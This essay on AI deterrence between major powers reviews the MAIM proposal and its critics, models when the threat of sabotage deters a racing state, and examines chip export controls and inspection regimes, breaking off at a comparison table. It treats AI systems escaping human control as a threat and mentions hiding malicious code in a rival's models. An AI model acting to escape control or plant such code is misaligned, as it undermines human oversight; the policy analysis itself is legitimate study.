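# Export controls and information-security agreements as supports for AI deterrence between major powers

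## AI deterrence and the agreements proposed to support it

AI deterrence means that a state holds back from seeking dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) for fear that rival states would disable the project. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which any nuclear attack would bring nuclear retaliation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI when the paper appeared. The paper focuses on superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argues that the leading AI powers already face a mutual threat of sabotage.

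Several kinds of agreement might support such a threat. Export control regimes, which use lists, licences, checks and penalties to govern who may receive a technology, could keep AI chips from dangerous buyers. Information-security agreements could commit states to protect dangerous AI secrets or limit their release. Other understandings could settle what one state may inspect or do inside another. The three authors propose measures of each kind, but present only some of them as supports for deterrence.

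### Chips, training and model weights

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a developer trains an advanced AI model by gathering an enormous amount of text and processing it on tens of thousands of specialised chips, then examines the result months later to find out what it can do. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, by adjusting them until the model performs well. Running the finished model for users also takes chips. The processing power used for training and running models is called compute, and most AI compute sits in large data centres, which supply thousands of chips with electricity and cooling.

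Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run them can use the model without the developer's oversight, remove its safeguards and adapt it for harmful work. Some people may get the weights by stealing them. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them once copies have spread.

AI chips are easier to count than algorithms or model weights. Few companies can make the chips that leading models need, and in 2025 "Superintelligence Strategy" described Taiwan as the sole source of the most advanced ones. Each chip is a physical object with a seller, a buyer and a location, and large numbers of chips need buildings and power equipment that satellites can photograph. Algorithms are much harder to track, since a researcher can memorize one and carry it across a border. Model weights fall between the two because producing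 them takes a great deal of compute, but copying them takes almost none and leaves nothing missing from an inventory.

Counting chips is useful only if chips largely determine what an AI developer can achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to create a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, as well as scaling laws, regular relations between compute and performance, that have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. They conclude that restrictions on compute substantially limit rogue actors. This inference is reasonable for a group that would have to train its own model, but weaker for one that obtains finished weights and needs only enough chips to run them. The correlation also does not fix how much compute a given ability will need in future, since better algorithms can lower the amount. Hendrycks and colleagues accept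 that AI development may, in the distant future, need less compute and less centralisation.

### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The strategy addresses three dangers: a state that uses AI to dominate others, terrorists or small pariah states that use it for mass harm, and AI systems that escape human control. Hendrycks and colleagues reject three alternative strategies. In their view, a hands-off policy that lets anyone buy chips and obtain advanced model weights would arm adversaries. A voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and because nobody could verify it. They also oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, had recommended in 2024. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not wait passively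 for the programme to succeed.

Their paper argues that when one state comes close to superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to intervene whether or not they expect it to keep control of the system. If it keeps control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for instance by finding the submarines and mobile launchers on which a rival's nuclear deterrent depends. If it loses control, every state is in danger, including the builder. Rivals also have a reason to intervene early. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Time article that announced the paper, notes that powerful AI may automate AI research and so give whoever has it first a growing lead.

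Proponents of AI deterrence argue that large AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and sabotage but very hard to protect, so a government that understands its position should hold back because it expects its own project to fail. Critics contest several of these premises. However, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports the one about spying, concluding that American projects will probably lack the security to hide their technical progress from China.

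Deterrence of this kind targets rival powers' intentions, since a deterred state could still build the project but chooses not to. Terrorists are less predictable, and a threat of retaliation may not deter them, so the second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, limits their capabilities. It has three branches. Compute security means tracking high-end chips and stopping their smuggling. Information security means protecting model weights and research ideas. AI security covers the safeguards that stop users of a publicly available system from using it for attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite controls on fissile material, chemical precursors and biological agents as precedents. They expect rivals to cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States did when it helped secure Russian nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse.

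Competitiveness, the third part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about protecting each state's own strength. It covers topics ranging from drone production and AI in military command to laws for AI agents and the political strains of automation. The paper suggests that a nation's power may come to depend on how many AI chips it holds. It warns that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut the West off from new chips, so it recommends that governments subsidise chip factories at home. A state that accepts this reasoning has a motive to hold as many chips as it can, and perhaps to leave its rival with few, which conflicts with any scheme in which the two guard chips together.

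### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank a state's possible actions against a rival's AI project by severity. Espionage against developers and their facilities is the least severe. Covert sabotage comes next and includes stealing model weights and secretly interfering with training. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply are more severe, followed by physical strikes on the same sites, which the authors think are probably unnecessary. Broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI, are the most severe.

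The escalation ladder is meant to keep the victim of a cyberattack from mistaking a response to its AI project for the start of a war. Nuclear rivals once mapped the steps that led to a launch, and the proposal is for AI powers to do the same. For this to work, each side's readiness to act must be common knowledge. Covert sabotage fits that requirement poorly, because a developer who blames a failed training run on bad luck has lost time but received no warning.

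The ladder also ranks responses without setting red lines, which are stated levels of activity or capability beyond which a rival threatens to act. The paper describes defining such thresholds as one of the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which are open-ended and have no clear test of success.

"Superintelligence Strategy", which Hendrycks and colleagues posted on 7 March 2025, changed its wording on sabotage in a revision on 14 April. In the executive summary that circulated in March, states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April version, such states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". Preventive sabotage removes a capability whatever its owner intends, whereas a deterrent threat lets the owner keep its other projects safe by stopping the destabilising one. The revision also narrows the possible targets from any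 competing project to those that a rival believes could bring a state dominance or escape human control, which requires somebody to be able to tell such projects from the rest.

The revision was only partial. The April abstract still has a bid for dominance being "met with preventive sabotage by rivals", and in the main text the authors still predict that states will act to disable threatening projects. The language of threats also predates April. In the week of the paper's release, the authors wrote in *Time* that rivals might turn to "threatening sabotage rather than cede power". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarised the strategy at the time, rivals would probably "threaten or employ" sabotage. The April change looks like a correction of emphasis. The latest text still includes both deterrence and preventive attack, and an agreement that suits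 one may not suit the other.

### Where the supports sit in the strategy

The measures that might support deterrence stand under two of the strategy's three headings.

| Measure | Heading | Main target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, tracking and inspection of AI chips | Nonproliferation | Terrorists and rogue states | Keep large stocks of compute in known hands |
| Protection of weights and research ideas | Nonproliferation | Terrorist groups and disloyal insiders | Prevent theft and leaks |
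| Ban on releasing the most dangerous weights | Nonproliferation | Developers of open-weight models | Prevent a spread that nobody could reverse |
| Transparency and inspection of AI projects | Deterrence | Rival powers | Tell destabilising projects from ordinary services |
| Understandings against fortified data centres | Deterrence | Rival powers | Keep projects open to disruption |
| Data centres in remote places | Deterrence | Rival powers | Keep cities out of the line of fire |

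The proposed understandings against fortified data centres have the closest Cold War parallel. Mutual assured destruction required both sides to stay vulnerable, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit defences that might have let one of them strike first and escape retaliation. A data centre deep underground might offer similar protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it would work. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and they say insiders and hackers could still get in. They still want a formal understanding, because even a rumour of such a data centre could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.

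Inspection would help states tell which data centres house a destabilising project and which only run services for consumers. A state that cannot tell may attack too widely or too soon. The authors argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspection, so that they need not depend on spies alone. They point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states accepted unarmed observation flights over their territory. They also suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that an AI system might examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project complies. Another of their proposals is joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together instead of each resorting to sabotage.

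Chip controls are less closely connected to deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues link the two at one point, arguing that a well-understood escalation ladder is worth little if a rogue regime or an extremist faction acquires a large stock of chips, because MAIM, like its nuclear model, restrains only rational actors. Chip controls would then help deterrence by keeping the number of actors small. This argument supports shared controls, which rival powers both apply to keep a technology from third parties, but not rival-directed controls, which one power uses to hold back the other. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would guard its chips as the United States guards its own. Yet their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China, whose cooperation the shared scheme needs. In a chart of the strategy, they also list export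 controls under competitiveness, as a means of securing a state's own access to chips.

Information security also supports deterrence indirectly. The paper calls for protection good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, and describes secrecy from a superpower as implausible. The one international agreement it spells out in this area would prohibit releasing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist. The prohibition is meant to keep engineered pathogens out of private hands, and any benefit to deterrence between Washington and Beijing would be a by-product.

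Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that proposes MAIM, does not treat any of these agreements as a precondition for it. The paper argues that the standoff arises without lengthy treaty negotiations, once states recognise their situation, and that treaties without a threat of force behind them would not last. Agreements then help maintain a deterrent that already exists. But the paper does not favour a standoff that continues for decades. It argues that the standoff should ideally give way to slow development of superintelligence under multilateral supervision, with negotiated sharing of the benefits. That would take far more agreement than the standoff does.

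Each proposed support raises three questions. The first is what it would have to do for deterrence, since several were designed with terrorists in mind. The second is who would have to accept it. Two governments could agree between themselves not to build fortified data centres, but a register of chips also needs the agreement of the firms that make and sell them, and a ban on releasing dangerous weights needs the agreement of every developer able to produce them. The third is how anyone could check compliance, since copying a file may not leave the trail of records that a shipment of chips does.

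## What deterrence would require of any supporting agreement

AI deterrence depends on four premises: a rival would see a destabilising project in time, the rival could disable it, the rival would be willing to do so, and the racing state knows all this. An agreement supports deterrence if it strengthens one or more of these premises without weakening the others even more.

Critics dispute all four. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to several of them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). Oscar Delaney's later IAPS analysis takes this reply into account. He considers a case in which the United States leads in AI and China tries to stop it, divides the argument for MAIM into three claims, and estimates how likely each is to be true.

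### Seeing the project in time

A rival has to detect a destabilising project and respond before the project's owner gains a decisive lead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare the time this takes with "breakout time", the time a state needs to secretly advance beyond the level of AI that others permit. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. They think rivals can probably see a good deal as long as leading models take many thousands of advanced chips to train. Early warning would be much harder if a state could reach a dangerous capability with a little extra training of a model it already had.

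A rival's chips and buildings may be easy to see even when its progress towards superintelligence is not. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that compute, chips and data centres are unreliable signs of this progress, because new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American developers spent on leading models. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. Arnold adds that foreign intelligence services would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, each with some work spread over different sites. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that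 understates its progress.

Even a spy inside a laboratory might not learn what a government needs to know about a model's abilities. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers themselves cannot predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Further training and added tools can also extend a finished model's abilities in ways its developers did not foresee.

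Abecassis argues that Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections is circular. A state cannot make a believable threat to respond to a crossed red line unless it can detect the crossing, and it may need inspections to do so. The state could instead threaten something easy to find, such as assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis regards that as a kind of blackmail that other states would have reason to resist.

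Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they attribute the danger to the development of superintelligence itself rather than to MAIM. Even if they are right, that does not show that a rival would see a project in time. Their argument about speed addresses the premise more directly. Arnold worries about a "fast takeoff", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as taking minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, AI systems that do research without human help would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to act.

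Delaney also expects months to years. He gives a probability of about 70 per cent to the first of his three claims, that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. For this to be true, China must understand the danger as well as detect the project. He notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could have accurate reports of American progress and still be unprepared for the result.

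### Disabling the project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already sabotage frontier AI development, which depends on hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer who tried to remove all these weaknesses would lose ground to competitors.

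However, damaging a project is easier than ending it. According to the MIRI essay, developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to the last sound copy. Malicious software that destroys hardware would have to reach different types of chips belonging to different organisations, and operators could cut the power before the software reached them all. Abecassis compares this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. He says it probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises he describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and AI development slows but does not stop. He acknowledges that he has seen only a limited number of these exercises.

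Physical attacks might not solve the problem. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the American policy research organisation RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney suggests an easier method, in which China hides malicious code in American models or merely claims to have done so. The United States might then distrust its AI in military work, where it would most need reliable systems to gain dominance.

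Sabotage may also become less effective over time, as better algorithms and chips reduce the need for big data centres. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that deterrence could slow progress but probably could not halt it permanently. Barnett and Scher ask whether a state could keep sabotaging a rival, since each attack may lead the victim to fix the vulnerability it exploited.

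Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on defence, which leaves less for research. If it fortifies its project despite repeated warnings, its rivals learn that its intentions are hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. This aim is more modest than stopping a project for good, and the value of sabotage then depends on what states do with the time they gain.

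### Being willing to act

A state that could disable a rival's project might still fear the response. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, cites the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The paper suggests that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Using missiles would add another danger because, according to Delaney's IAPS analysis, China apparently cannot launch a long-range conventional strike that the United States would know was not nuclear.

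China may also see less need to act than MAIM assumes. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that Chinese AI was only about six months behind American AI in 2025, and thought China could very likely steal a leading model if it tried. A state that can catch up by theft has less reason to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. If so, no single step would give a state absolute dominance or justify a war to prevent it.

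Hendrycks and Khoja think a sudden change is much more likely, because they expect fully automated research to widen a small lead quickly. Much of the dispute about willingness to sabotage depends on this forecast. Sabotage risks a lot for a small benefit if progress stays gradual, but waiting may be the greater risk if automated research produces a sudden jump.

Current norms also discourage attacks on AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat AI training as a normal activity and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals and prepare attacks when much less is at stake.

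Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge, made in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They say this description better fits the bid for dominance, since sabotage would be a form of self-defence.

Delaney's second claim is that if China expected to lose its power, it would sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months. He puts the probability at about 60 per cent. He thinks the strategic case for sabotage is strong, but that leaders and institutions may find it hard to begin. An American promise to leave China alone would not remove China's reason to act, because the United States could break the promise once it was dominant.

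A state's willingness to attack also depends on the method. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, so a covert cyberattack on a training run would set less of a precedent than a physical strike on a data centre. States would therefore be readier to use cyberattacks, but a developer could repair the damage from them more easily.

### Convincing the racing state

The final premise requires the racing state to know what would provoke an attack and to believe that the attack would come. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no event as unmistakable as the launch of a nuclear missile. Delaney suggests that the United States could add data centres and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Strategists call this tactic "salami slicing".

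Hendrycks and Khoja draw a red line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that AI systems carry out with full autonomy. They say sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing its own successors. Abecassis thinks this line is too close to the danger, because AI's help to researchers increases smoothly and a state might need very little time to turn automated software development into a decisive weapon. He would place red lines earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Rivals could monitor those activities more easily, but the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

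Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would not work. They expect talks between governments to make ambiguous lines clearer over time, and say that early, limited sabotage could signal that a state had crossed one. The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect, however, because two governments could look at the same AI laboratory and disagree about whether a recursion had begun, whereas everyone would recognise a nationwide power failure.

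According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, deterrence also requires that decision-makers on each side already believe the other regards AI beyond a certain point as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance. A government that regards superintelligence as a fantasy may not take the other side's warnings seriously.

Delaney's third claim is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, and he again gives it about 60 per cent. He thinks the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But hawks in Washington might see concessions as weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little.

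Multiplying the three estimates gives roughly 25 per cent, which is Delaney's figure for the chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but the odds fall quickly when an argument depends on several claims. Even if each claim had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be only about 50 per cent.

### How likely failure has to be

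A simple model shows how likely failure must be before it deters a state. Suppose that a successful project brings its owner a gain of G, that a project costs its owner C if rivals stop it, and that holding back counts as zero. Let q be the chance that rivals detect and stop the project. On average, racing is then worth

(1 − q) × G − q × C

A state that decides by averages will hold back when this figure is below zero. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

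q > G / (G + C)

If a state gains 9 when its project succeeds (G) and loses 1 when the project is stopped (C), the chance of being stopped (q) must exceed 0.9 to deter it. A rival that detects 90 per cent of projects and successfully sabotages 90 per cent of those it detects stops only 81 per cent. Racing is then still worth 0.9 on average, because a 19 per cent chance of gaining 9 outweighs an 81 per cent chance of losing 1. To deter the project, the rival would need a success rate of about 95 per cent at both detection and sabotage. If C rises to 9, however, q has to exceed only 0.5, and a rival that stops 81 per cent of projects easily deters them.

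Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the size of C, which Rehman and colleagues argue may be small. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or rivals destroy it. If those losses are about equal, C is close to zero, because it is defined relative to holding back. The threshold then approaches 1, meaning that a state would be deterred only if it were nearly certain to fail.

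Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the expense of fortification offers a partial answer, because a racing state would pay for defences whether or not its project succeeded. In the example where G is 9, C is 1 and q is 0.81, any extra cost above 0.9 would make the expected payoff from racing negative. This threshold assumes that the defences do not reduce q, even though a state would build them to do so.

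Rivals could also raise C by threatening assets beyond the AI project. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while attacking other assets is punishment. Abecassis doubts that sabotage alone could outweigh the prospect of world dominance, so he thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, which he warns would bring a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. Agreements that help rivals detect or interrupt projects raise q and so reduce the need to threaten punishment.

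A state's fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first can raise the threshold as much as its own ambition can. Suppose a state that holds back expects an average loss of H from this risk. A successful project would then bring G and also prevent H, so the condition becomes q > (G + H) / (G + H + C). If all three values are 9, q must exceed about 0.67, compared with 0.5 without that fear. Inspections could help by making a secret project easier to catch and by reassuring each state that its rival does not have one.

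### Why the number of racers matters

A threat that deters one cautious government may not deter every government or private group. If several actors race anyway, their rivals have to stop all of them, since a single success could bring dominance or a loss of control. If rivals have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each racer, and the outcomes are independent, their chance of stopping two racers is about 90 per cent (0.95²), and their chance of stopping ten is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten, they would need about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one.

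The outcomes would probably not be independent, because a training method that left little for satellites to see could help several racers at once. This correlation would raise the chance that rivals stopped all ten above 60 per cent, but any failure would be more likely to involve several projects. The original calculation also applies to one state that tries ten times. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of escaping sabotage, the state has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

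A project is more likely to be stopped if more states are able to sabotage it. Two rivals that each had an independent 81 per cent chance of stopping a project would together stop it about 96 per cent of the time, enough to deter in the example where the threshold was 90 per cent. Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. But every additional state able to carry out sabotage could also misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

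### What the model leaves out

The model treats q as a fixed number, but q depends on what rivals are willing to risk. If sabotage could lead to war, a rival may decide not to act, and the racing state may count on that. It can also encourage restraint by threatening massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could do this instead of accepting MAIM, while also fortifying its projects and making its progress hard to judge. They call the approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination about red lines.

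The model also assumes that rivals attack only states that race. A state has less reason to hold back if it expects that it could be attacked by mistake anyway. If a state that holds back still has a chance r of losing C to a mistaken attack, the threshold rises to (G + rC) / (G + C). With G and C both at 9, a one-in-five chance of a mistaken attack raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6.

Suspicion can also build on itself. Arnold's AI Frontiers article describes a state that expects its rival to attack it for seeming close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. The rival can reason the same way. Rehman and colleagues warned that MAIM could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

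Governments do not decide by averages alone. Abecassis notes that a cautious leader might refuse a gamble that was favourable on average, while a frightened or ambitious one might accept an unfavourable one. Nobody knows the value of G either. If leaders believed that a successful project might escape their control, G would be smaller and deterrence easier, but they might still continue for reasons unrelated to military power. Barnett and Scher warn that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek dominance over each other, they might rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

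### Five tests for an agreement

Barnett and Scher argue that the stability of a system based on threats of sabotage depends mainly on how well states can see each other's AI progress, how well they can sabotage it, and how long a breakout would take. They add that states need a well-understood escalation ladder. Together with the calculation about the number of racers, these factors suggest five tests for an agreement meant to support AI deterrence:

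- Few capable actors: the agreement should limit the number of states and groups that could carry out a destabilising project.
- Visible projects: it should help rivals detect a destabilising project and recognise a harmless one.
- Openness to interruption: it should leave rivals able to stop a project, whether through sabotage or through a method they have agreed in advance.
- No sudden dash: it should lengthen breakout time, so that a state that breaks the rules cannot finish before its rivals respond.
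- Clear red lines: it should make each side's limits, and the likely response to crossing them, easier to understand.

An agreement can meet one requirement of deterrence and fail another. Barnett and Scher give the example of security at AI laboratories, which would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing dangerous models, but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage the work. Deterrence needs both because it depends on capable actors being few and their projects being visible and open to interruption. Limits on AI infrastructure create less conflict between requirements. If states dismantled some data centres or chip factories, a secret project would take longer, but both sides would have to give up valuable technology.

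Some researchers at RAND reject the idea that rivals should be able to interrupt each other's projects. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also proposes that the United States hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure to make an attack less likely to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to make the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

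Mazarr argues that peace between the nuclear powers in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that a constant threat to strike first reverses this logic. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing some of its own, but if China did the same, both would find it harder to tell what the other was building. An agreement that allowed both countries to hide and fortify their data centres would suit his strategy but fail the tests of visibility and openness to interruption.

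## Export controls that rivals keep together against third parties

Shared controls mainly affect how many actors could carry out a destabilising project. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, and argue that this would benefit both rival powers. If a terrorist group obtained enough chips to run a model that could design pathogens, it would endanger people in both countries. Each power therefore benefits when the other keeps track of its own chips, even if the two agree on little else.

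The precedent for these shared controls is the Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States worked to secure Russian weapons materials after the Soviet collapse. The United States still wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used to make nuclear bombs.

Nunn–Lugar shows that former enemies can cooperate on guarding dangerous goods, but it did not require either government to turn away paying customers, as chip controls would. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on whom to refuse, and they may not. In June 2026 the Australia Group (2026), whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods, discussed weapons concerns about Russia, Iran and North Korea, all of which have close ties with China.

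### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

The comparison works best for production. Uranium enrichment and chip manufacture both need rare equipment and a lot of money, and chips may be easier to control at the source. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Chips are also separate objects that can carry serial numbers, whereas enrichment plants handle uranium in bulk, so inspectors have to measure it.

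Uranium and chips both have civilian uses. An inspector can test whether uranium is enriched for a reactor or a bomb, but no test of a chip shows whether it will run a shopping assistant or help design a virus. Belfield therefore proposes controlling very few chips. He and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Such narrow controls would spare most of the electronics trade, though most of the controlled chips would still do civilian work.

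Chips also age much faster than uranium, which Belfield counts as an advantage. Stockpiled chips become uncompetitive within months or years, so suppliers can hold a state back by withholding new generations. However, a terrorist group does not need to compete with leading developers. It can still run a stolen or openly published model on old chips, so a control system has to keep tracking them after leading companies no longer want them.

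Remote use is a more serious difference. A bomb-maker needs to possess the uranium, but a customer can rent chips over the internet from a data centre on another continent. Regulators can therefore learn from a licence where the chips are, but not who is using them.

Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but nothing comparable sets a minimum amount of compute for a dangerous model. Belfield accepts that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if adding compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

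### From threshold to disposal

A control system first needs a threshold that separates the chips and quantities it covers from ordinary trade. Belfield reports that by 2024 several governments had begun to single out models trained with 10²⁶ computing operations or more. Suppose that one advanced chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a plausible figure for NVIDIA's H100. The number of chip-days in such a training run is then

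10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

About 32,000 chips could finish the run in 90 days, 10,000 chips would need more than nine months, and 1,000 would need almost eight years. A system meant to stop training on this scale could therefore lose track of a few hundred chips without much harm. But if better algorithms halved the compute required for a dangerous ability, half as many chips could train it in the same time. A system meant to stop people from running an already trained model would have to detect far smaller losses.

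Above the threshold, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a licence for each sale, a record of every later transfer, visits to check that the buyer still has the chips, verified disposal, and penalties for violations. To see what the two powers would learn from these measures, suppose an American company designs 20,000 chips, a Taiwanese factory makes them, and a data-centre operator in a third country wants to buy them. The chips could complete the training run described above in about 145 days.

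The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that issues export licences, and identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Washington then knows who wants the chips and can refuse, but Beijing learns nothing unless the two powers have agreed to share decisions. If they shared only refusals, Beijing could stop a Chinese supplier from filling the order instead, but it would not know where the approved chips had gone.

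Governments measure nuclear shipments before and after transit. Similarly, a chip seller could count the chips it ships, and the buyer could count those that arrive. If the second count were lower, Washington would know that somebody had diverted part of the order. Beijing would find out only if it could see both counts, for instance in a shared register.

Once the chips are installed, officers visit the data centre and compare them with the declared inventory. If the officers are American, Beijing has to rely on Washington's report. It might suspect the officers of spying, or of overlooking undeclared chips held by a US-friendly state. A joint or international team would give both powers the same evidence, although they would still have to agree on how the team should inspect.

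**Resale.** Two years later, the operator sells 4,000 chips to a company in a neighbouring country. Hendrycks and colleagues would exempt firms with good records from some licensing if they reported every resale or relocation. Belfield would add a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip. A report to a common register would give both powers the chips' new address. If the operator sold the chips secretly, the powers might not find out until the next audit.

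The operator then rents 10,000 of the remaining chips to a foreign customer for several months. The chips don't move, so the register stays accurate, and neither power learns about the rental from it. Belfield suggests that governments make cloud companies report very large computing jobs, which would fill part of this gap.

When the operator declares the chips obsolete, officials watch their destruction, because chips reported as scrap could otherwise be resold. Both powers can then remove the chips from their estimates. An operator that broke the rules could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. The ban would be much less effective if the other power were willing to sell the operator replacements.

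If a Chinese company had made the chips, Beijing would have held the original records and Washington would have relied on Beijing to share them. As long as American companies and their partners supply most of the advanced chips, most of the information would flow from Washington to Beijing. That might make the arrangement attractive to China, though it would be awkward while American controls deny China the same chips.

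### Three existing regimes

Governments already coordinate export controls through several groups of supplier states. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual use export controls*, none of these groups is based on a treaty or other legally binding agreement. All decide by consensus, and each member carries out the controls itself. Three of them are the closest models for chip controls.

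| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Nuclear materials, equipment and related dual-use items | Chemical and biological materials and related equipment | Conventional arms and dual-use technologies |
| Members | 48 governments, including the United States, Russia and China | 42 countries and the European Union, but neither Russia nor China | 42 states, including Russia but not China |
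| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Legal force | Political commitment, alongside a treaty duty | Political commitment | Political commitment |
| Checking | International inspectors visit recipients under separate agreements | International inspectors check for chemical weapons but not biological ones | No inspections |

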